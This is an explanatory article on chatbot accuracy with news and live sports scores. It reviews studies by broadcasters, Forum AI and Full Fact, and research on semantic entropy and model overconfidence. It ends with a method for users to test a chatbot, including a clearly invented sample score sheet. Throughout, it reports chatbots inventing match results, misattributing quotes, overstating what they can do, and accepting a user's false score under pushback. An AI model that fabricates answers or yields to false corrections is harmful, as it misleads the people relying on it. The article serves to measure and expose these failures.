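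When the EBU (2025) published the study, it said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures. A Polish readership-research organisation repeated the study in Polish, and Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the results as similar.

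More recently, the start-up Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The figure for Grok was nearly 52 per cent.

Forum AI's much worse result isn't directly comparable with the broadcasters' 17 per cent, because Forum AI counted any factual error and the broadcasters' figure covers only serious ones. With minor inaccuracies included, the broadcasters' figure rises to 48 per cent. The two studies also used different questions, and Forum AI had its own AI model do the grading, so comparing their results doesn't show whether chatbots got better or worse between 2025 and 2026.

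### Full Fact's questions before and after a fact check

The British charity Full Fact found a way to test chatbots when the web has little good information about a claim. In February 2026, its reporters began asking ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini a neutrally worded question about each claim they were investigating, just before publishing their own article. They asked again once the article was online.

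In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, many of them about pictures. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair window as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

The second round of questions went better, but unevenly:

- Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself.
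- Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to identify an image of Earth as AI-generated, while two other Gemini models still gave incorrect information.
- Grok dropped a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

Some of this improvement would have happened without any fact check, because chatbots' answers vary. If you repeat only the questions they got wrong, they will get a few right by chance. But several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is decent evidence that the articles led to those corrections.

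Like the screenshots discussed earlier, the 39 errors don't give a rate without a total. If five models each answered 50 questions, 39 wrong answers would be about 16 per cent. With 500 questions each, it would be under 2 per cent. The rate also depends on whether three models' wrong answers about one picture count as one error or three. Even with a total, the rate would apply only to claims that a fact checker had found worth investigating, which are presumably harder than most people's questions.

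OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, not the ChatGPT app, and had supplied links to social media posts, not the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection about the API is fair, since the same model can have different tools in different products. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had got in touch, by which time the web contained articles debunking many of the claims.

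### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since started a benchmark with a fixed list of questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its team asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Two of the benchmark's five criteria are timeliness, which includes recognising when knowledge may be stale, and consistency from one day to the next.

According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, several models asked when England last won a major football trophy answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. England's women won the European Championship in both years, so the 2022 answer was outdated rather than invented. A researcher who asked only once would have marked the same chatbot right or wrong depending on the day.

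Another error fits neither label. On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 people had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had apparently taken the total up to and including 1 August and subtracted July's arrivals, but not those on 1 August. No source gave this figure, although the numbers behind it were all genuine. Graders can recognise such an error only by working out how the chatbot reached its answer.

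Full Fact says the models were reliable on many of the questions, and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones.

### The missing figure for live scores

None of these studies set out to measure how often current chatbots invent the score of a match that is still being played or that finished the same day. The closest is an informal check in Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?*, in which a journalist asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude five questions in autumn 2026. All three correctly named Spain as the winners of that summer's World Cup, but this was a single question about one of the most heavily reported matches in the world, asked months after it ended.

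The larger studies' percentages can't be used as the missing rate for live scores either. The broadcasters chose their questions well in advance and warn that this left them with fewer stories that were still developing, which assistants are known to handle badly. The rate for live scores could therefore be higher, but it could also be lower because some chatbots now have score feeds. The broadcasters also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. The tests with broken tools described earlier can't provide the rate, since they don't measure how often a real score lookup breaks.

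Even a direct measurement could mislead if it mixed questions asked at different times. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about tonight's match, 100 during play and 900 the next morning. If it invents a result for 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second, the overall rate is 2.9 per cent, but the rate for fans who ask during play is about seven times that.

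## How can a user test a chatbot for invented results?

No published study measures how often chatbots invent live scores, but anyone can test their own chatbot in an evening by asking it 20 questions and checking the answers against a league website. The result applies only to that product, with those settings, on that night. The test can show that the chatbot invents scores and roughly how current its data is, but 20 questions are too few to show that it never invents a score.

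### Choosing and asking the 20 questions

Before starting, the user writes down the product, the plan, the model named on the screen, the search setting (off, automatic or always on) and the time zone. The user also turns off memory and custom instructions if the product allows it, because a saved favourite team or details from an earlier chat could get into the context. For each question, the user notes the time and copies the whole answer, including any links.

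Then pick four fixtures of each of these five kinds:

| Kind | What to pick | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finished long ago | Well-reported matches from years before the model's cutoff, such as cup finals | The final score |
| Finished today | Matches that ended in the past few hours | The final score |
| In progress | Matches with at least two goals so far | The current score, and that the match isn't over |
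| Not yet started | Matches that kick off later the same day | That the match hasn't started |
| Never scheduled | Two real clubs, on a past date when they didn't meet | That there was no such match |

The questions about old matches are controls. They show how the chatbot answers when it has the information, and whether it declines every question.

You can cover three of the kinds with the same four evening matches by asking about them before kick-off, in the second half and half an hour after the final whistle. Because the clubs stay the same, differences in their fame can't explain any change in the answers. However, you test fewer clubs this way.

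A question about a match in progress is a better test once some goals have been scored. Decision Science News' *Most soccer matches are within one goal of 1-0* gives an average of 2.6 goals for 52,017 English matches from 1993 to 2016. If goals came at an even rate, about 75 per cent of matches would still be 0–0 after ten minutes ($e^{-2.6 \times 10/90} \approx 0.75$), so a chatbot that always answered "0–0" would usually be right at that stage.

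Matches that were never scheduled take the most care. In the Premier League, each club hosts each opponent once a season. If Northport's league works the same way and Northport hosts Eastvale on 14 November, it can't also have hosted Eastvale in the league on 24 October. The clubs could also meet in a cup, so the user needs to name the competition and check both clubs' fixture lists.

A user can ask each question in a fresh chat with the same wording, such as "Score of Northport v Eastvale, men's league, 14 November 2026?" This has no verb, so unlike "Who won?" it doesn't suggest that the match is over. The date makes the question easier, because some models decline to answer mainly when the question includes a recent date. Asking "Who won tonight's game?" about a couple of the matches afterwards will show whether the chatbot depends on the date.

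It helps to mix the kinds of question as far as the kick-off times allow, because a free plan can run out of searches partway through the test. If that happens during four questions of the same kind, the chatbot will look worse at that kind than it should. Repeating a question about a finished match at the end is a quick way to check whether the searches have run out.

A user can keep the league's official page open and grade each answer in the minute it arrives as correct and supported, stale, fabricated, or an abstention. If a goal is scored while the chatbot is writing, the user can accept the score before or after it.

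### Four follow-up questions

A user can ask the chatbot for a link to the page with the score, then open it. The page has to be about the right match and show that score as an actual score, not a prediction. A good link supports the answer, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot used that page the first time, because the request for a link may have triggered a new search.

That seems to have happened to Adam Tow, a software developer who asked ChatGPT whether any NFL (American football) game had ended 32–19. In *ChatGPT fumbles NFL football facts*, Tow (2024) writes that ChatGPT said the Cleveland Browns had beaten the New York Giants by that score on 15 October 1967. When he asked for a link, it said it could find no record of the game. It then gave the real game between the teams, played two weeks later, which the Giants won 38–34, and this time it cited sources.

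Next, a user can ask for a detail that a bare scoreline doesn't contain, such as who scored the second goal, and check the answer against the match page. If the match finished 1–0, the right answer is that there wasn't a second goal. Tow had asked for the full scoring record, and ChatGPT listed every score in the game that never happened, but the Browns' touchdowns, kicks, field goal and safety add up to 33 points, not the stated 32.

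A chatbot can read a 2–1 score from a feed that doesn't list goalscorers, then make up who scored, so a wrong detail doesn't prove that the score was invented too. In a case like this, the user can mark the score as right and the detail as fabricated.

Then repeat the original question in five fresh chats. The next part of this section explains how to read the results.

You can also dispute an answer you know is right, for example by saying "No, it finished 1–1." It's best to do this last and then close the chat, because the false score stays in the context. A chatbot with a good source should stick to its answer or look it up again. If it accepts the false score, you can't rely on it to confirm a score in conversation, though its first answer may still have come from a proper lookup.

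A chatbot may give in for reasons unrelated to evidence, as with Gemini and the golf. Tow also asked ChatGPT about a 9–9 tie, which he says has never happened in the NFL. ChatGPT named a game from 1975, withdrew it, named one from 1933 and withdrew that too, but only the second withdrawal followed any new evidence.

### Different scores and matching scores

Full Fact's daily questions showed how much a chatbot's answers can vary, and a user can check for this variation by asking for the final score of a finished match in five fresh chats. The match has only one final score, so if the chats give three different scores, at least two of those scores are wrong.

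Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement called semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they had models answer each question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Northport won 3–1" and "It finished 3–1 to Northport" would count as the same answer. In the simplest version, if $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

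$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. If ten chats produce 3–1 four times, 2–1 three times, 1–1 twice and 0–1 once, the value is 1.28.

The entropy depends on how you group the answers. If you group the same ten by winner, you get seven wins for Northport, two draws and one win for Eastvale, and the entropy falls to 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues had a similar problem when their software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

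Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. So, given a random wrong answer and a random right one, it rated the wrong one as more uncertain about 79 per cent of the time. A simpler measure that ignored meaning averaged 0.691.

They also used it on longer answers. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers agreed with the original claim. A user can test "Northport won 3–1, with a late header from their captain" the same way, by asking about the score and the last goal in separate chats.

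#### Why agreement proves much less

If five chats give the same score, the model may have looked it up correctly each time, or it may have repeated the same guess. If a model with no information gives 2–1 a quarter of the time, five chats will all give 2–1 only about 0.1 per cent of the time ($0.25^5$). If it gives 2–1 nine times in ten, all five will give 2–1 59 per cent of the time.

Five answers from the same model are also not independent checks. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) points out that every answer comes from the same weights and training data, so a systematic mistake appears in all of them instead of averaging out. With search on, five chats can copy the same false page.

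Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method, semantic entropy, doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, and later researchers have found many examples of this. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that semantic entropy rates an answer as reliable if every sample repeats the same error. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness.

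A model can be both wrong and certain, and this isn't rare, at least in small models. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found questions that open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters could answer, then reworded the prompts in ways that led to mistakes. One version opened like a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers passed the researchers' threshold for certainty. Because the models could answer the original questions, these percentages don't apply to a match missing from their training data.

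How often repeated answers agree also depends partly on sampling randomness, a setting that most chat apps don't show. *HACK* (2025) measured semantic entropy in Mistral models and found even more high-certainty hallucinations at lower randomness. A developer who lowers this setting can therefore make a chatbot's guesses match more often without giving it any new information.

Models can also give consistent but wrong answers on tasks other than trivia questions. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three models on selecting genes from experimental results using a statistical threshold. Repeated runs produced nearly identical lists, but these sometimes had little or no overlap with the reference list.

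Agreement between repeated answers is still some evidence that they are right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models on multi-step questions, and all four were right more often on tasks where they behaved consistently. This pattern did not hold on the hardest questions, where 52 of 61 consistent cases were marked wrong. But the paper defined "hard" as questions that models got right less than 40 per cent of the time, so most answers to them were bound to be wrong.

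Different scores don't always mean the chatbot is guessing, either. Ganesh and Shokri found that adding retrieval can introduce new inconsistencies, and two searches may find two different pages. In a live match, a team may have scored between chats. It's best to run this follow-up on a finished match, where the score can't change, or on one that hasn't started, where any score is wrong.

### Asking "Do you have live access?"

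When asked whether it can see live scores, a chatbot whose context lists its tools may well answer correctly, but others will just write a plausible answer. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that the same prompt can produce different answers about what a model can do.

Models are generally poor judges of their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at various tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), slightly changing a task changed models' judgements of whether they could do it in more than 45 per cent of cases. Neither paper tested access to live scores.

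When a user asks a chatbot whether it has live access, a "no" is stronger evidence than a "yes". Suppose that chatbots with live access say "yes" 95 per cent of the time and those without it say "yes" 60 per cent of the time (both figures are made up). If access starts out as likely as not, a "yes" raises the chance only to 61 per cent ($0.95/1.55$), while a "no" lowers it to 11 per cent ($0.05/0.45$). Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* similarly advises users to take it seriously when a chatbot admits that it isn't sure.

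A chatbot that truthfully says it can look up live scores may still not do so for your question, or the lookup may fail. Asking for the score of a match in progress tests for both problems.

### What 20 questions can rule out

If a chatbot invents scores at a rate $p$, and the questions are independent, it gets through $n$ of them without an invention with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5 per cent of the time is

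$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Questions with no inventions | Highest rate still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A chatbot that invents nothing in 20 test answers could still be inventing about one answer in seven in general use. Only four of those questions cover any single kind of fixture, such as matches in progress, so even if all four answers are clean, the chatbot could be inventing half its answers of that kind. To lower that limit to 5 per cent, you would need clean answers to 60 questions on matches in progress.

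The real limits are wider, because four questions asked within ten minutes may all depend on the same feed and so aren't fully independent. The 14 per cent also applies only to this mix of fixtures, in which a fifth of the questions are about matches that never existed. Most people ask about such matches less often.

Showing that a chatbot invents results is much easier than showing that it doesn't. If a chatbot invents a score for 30 per cent of matches in progress, asking about four such matches will catch it at least once 76 per cent of the time.

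### How far luck can go

English football produces few different scorelines. A chart by rahul shows 60 in 211,780 matches since 1888, and Sears found that five of them made up about two-thirds of the results in the Premier League's first 21 seasons.

The most common football score is probably 1–1, at about 12 per cent of matches. Balls.ie's *What's the most frequent scoreline in football history* puts it at 11 per cent of games from 1901 to 2012, and The City Ground's *Full-Time Scorelines* lists it in 12.25 per cent of one club's matches. Decision Science News gives 1–0 as the most common score, at nearly 20 per cent, but that figure counts a win for either team, and someone guessing a 1–0 win also has to pick the winner.

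If 12 per cent of matches end 1–1, a chatbot that always answered "1–1" would get three out of three right about 0.2 per cent of the time ($0.12^3 = 0.0017$).

Even good forecasters rarely predict exact scores. In *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten AI assistants forecast the whole tournament before it began and got between 7 and 14 per cent of the exact scores right in the 72 group matches. In *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026), three specialised forecasting systems got 10 to 14.7 per cent right on 150 Premier League matches.

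The assistants did much better at picking the result, getting 58 to 64 per cent of wins and draws right. This is why it matters what you count as a hit:

| What counts as a hit | One match | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Right winner or draw, best assistant's rate | 64% | 26% |
| Within one goal of 2–1, for either team | 53% | 15% |
| A 1–0 win for either team | Nearly 20% | 0.8% |
| Exact score, best assistants' rate | 14% | 0.3% |
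| Exactly 1–1 | 12% | 0.2% |

If you grade only the winner in a test of three matches, a chatbot with no access to scores has about a one in four chance of naming all three winners correctly. Giving credit for a close score makes the test nearly as easy to pass by guessing.

These figures apply only if you choose the three matches beforehand. If you ask about eight matches and then pick out the correct answers, a chatbot that guesses 1–1 every time has about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least three right. The chatbot's confidence is also a poor guide when the test result is unclear. Across the ten assistants Shianifar and Faiud studied, average stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy.

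### A sample score sheet

**Every club, time and answer in this sheet is invented.** The test took place on 14 November 2026 on a free plan, with search set to automatic and memory off. The four evening matches kicked off at 20:00.

| Kind | Time | Fixture | League page | Chatbot's answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long ago | 19:00 | Northport v Oldmere, 2015 cup final | 2–0 | 2–0 | Right |
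| Long ago | 19:02 | Eastvale v Ashdale, 2018 cup final | 1–3 | 1–3 | Right |
| Long ago | 19:04 | Harwold v Fenmouth, 2011 cup final | 4–2 | 4–2 | Right |
| Long ago | 19:06 | Millhaven v Stonebeck, 2009 league | 0–1 | "I don't know" | Abstained |
| Not started | 19:30 | Northport v Eastvale | 20:00 kick-off | "Not started" | Right |
| Not started | 19:32 | Millhaven v Stonebeck | 20:00 kick-off | "Not started" | Right |
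| Not started | 19:34 | Harwold v Oldmere | 20:00 kick-off | "Not started" | Right |
| Not started | 19:36 | Fenmouth v Ashdale | 20:00 kick-off | "Fenmouth won 2–1" | Fabricated |
| In progress | 21:20 | Northport v Eastvale | 2–1 | 1–0 | Stale |
| In progress | 21:22 | Millhaven v Stonebeck | 0–2 | 0–1 | Stale |
| In progress | 21:24 | Harwold v Oldmere | 1–1 | 1–1 | Right |
| In progress | 21:26 | Fenmouth v Ashdale | 3–0 | 2–0 | Stale |
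| Finished today | 22:20 | Northport v Eastvale | 2–2 | 2–2 | Right |
| Finished today | 22:22 | Millhaven v Stonebeck | 0–2 | 0–2 | Right |
| Finished today | 22:24 | Harwold v Oldmere | 1–2 | 1–2 | Right |
| Finished today | 22:26 | Fenmouth v Ashdale | 4–0 | 4–0 | Right |
| Never scheduled | 22:30 | Northport v Eastvale, 24 October | No match | "No such match" | Right |
| Never scheduled | 22:32 | Millhaven v Stonebeck, 24 October | No match | "I can't find it" | Abstained |
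| Never scheduled | 22:34 | Harwold v Oldmere, 24 October | No match | "Harwold won 2–1" | Fabricated |
| Never scheduled | 22:36 | Fenmouth v Ashdale, 24 October | No match | "No such match" | Right |

The chatbot got 13 answers right, declined to answer twice, gave three stale scores and invented two results. It clearly has some access to current data, since it got all four of the evening's final scores right, including a 4–0. Someone who always guessed the most common score would have about a 0.02 per cent chance of getting four in a row right.

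During play, though, it was behind. The league page lists the time of each goal, so you can work out when each of the chatbot's scores was true:

| Match | The chatbot's score was true | Asked at | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northport v Eastvale | 20:31 to 21:06 | 21:20 | 14 to 49 minutes |
| Millhaven v Stonebeck | 21:02 to 21:11 | 21:22 | 11 to 20 minutes |
| Harwold v Oldmere | From 20:40 | 21:24 | 0 to 44 minutes |
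| Fenmouth v Ashdale | 20:38 to 21:09 | 21:26 | 17 to 48 minutes |

A single delay of 17 to 20 minutes fits all four. Even the correct 1–1 may have come from an old page and been right only because nobody had scored recently. A constant delay would suggest a slow feed. Ordinary web search would more likely produce a different delay for each match, depending on when it last stored each page.

A guessed score can match an earlier real score by chance, because every match starts at 0–0 and passes through other low scores. Four guesses are less likely to all fit the same short delay. The times on the linked pages would show whether the chatbot gave old scores or invented them.

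The two invented results can have different causes. Suppose the link for Fenmouth's 2–1 win opens a preview that predicted a 2–1 score. The search worked, but the chatbot reported a forecast as a result. For Harwold's October match, suppose it gives no link, and five new chats produce 2–1, 1–0, 3–1 and two denials that the match took place. The inconsistent answers show that the chatbot was guessing.

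Two invented results in 20 is 10 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. The sheet is good evidence that this chatbot gives out-of-date scores during matches and sometimes invents results, but it gives only a very rough idea of how often.

### What the pattern across the five kinds means

Access to data and a habit of inventing are separate things, and a chatbot can have both. These are the typical patterns:

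| Kind of fixture | No access, abstains | No access, invents | Delayed access | Live access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished long ago | Mostly right | Mostly right | Right | Right |
| Finished today | Abstains | Scores that vary between chats | Right, except for the latest matches | Right |
| In progress | Abstains | Scores that may never have been true | Earlier scores | Current scores |
| Not yet started | Abstains or gives no score | A final score | "Not started" | "Not started" |
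| Never scheduled | Abstains | A final score | "No such match" | "No such match" |

Matches that finished today are the best test of whether a chatbot can look up results. A chatbot without search can't look up those scores, while a delayed source will usually include them. If the chatbot declines to give scores for matches in progress but gets today's finished ones right, it probably has search but no live feed.

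Matches that haven't started or never existed are the most useful for detecting invention, because they have no true score. If the chatbot still gives one, it either invented the score or took it from a different match or a prediction. Opening the link it cites should show which.

Answers about matches in progress are the hardest to interpret on their own, because a wrong score may be out of date rather than invented. If Northport lead 2–1 after scoring first and conceding an equaliser, a chatbot's answer of 0–0, 1–0 or 1–1 could be out of date, but 3–1 can't be, because the match has never had that score.

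### A short check for tonight's score

Opening the league's own site or app is usually quickest. To use a chatbot instead:

1. Ask, "What's the score in Northport v Eastvale right now? Give me the match minute and a link to the page."
2. Open the link, and check the teams, the competition, the date and whether the page shows the match as live or finished.
3. If the chatbot gives a final score, check that enough time has passed since kick-off for the match to have ended.
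4. If there is no link, or the page doesn't show the score, treat the answer as a guess and go to the league's site.
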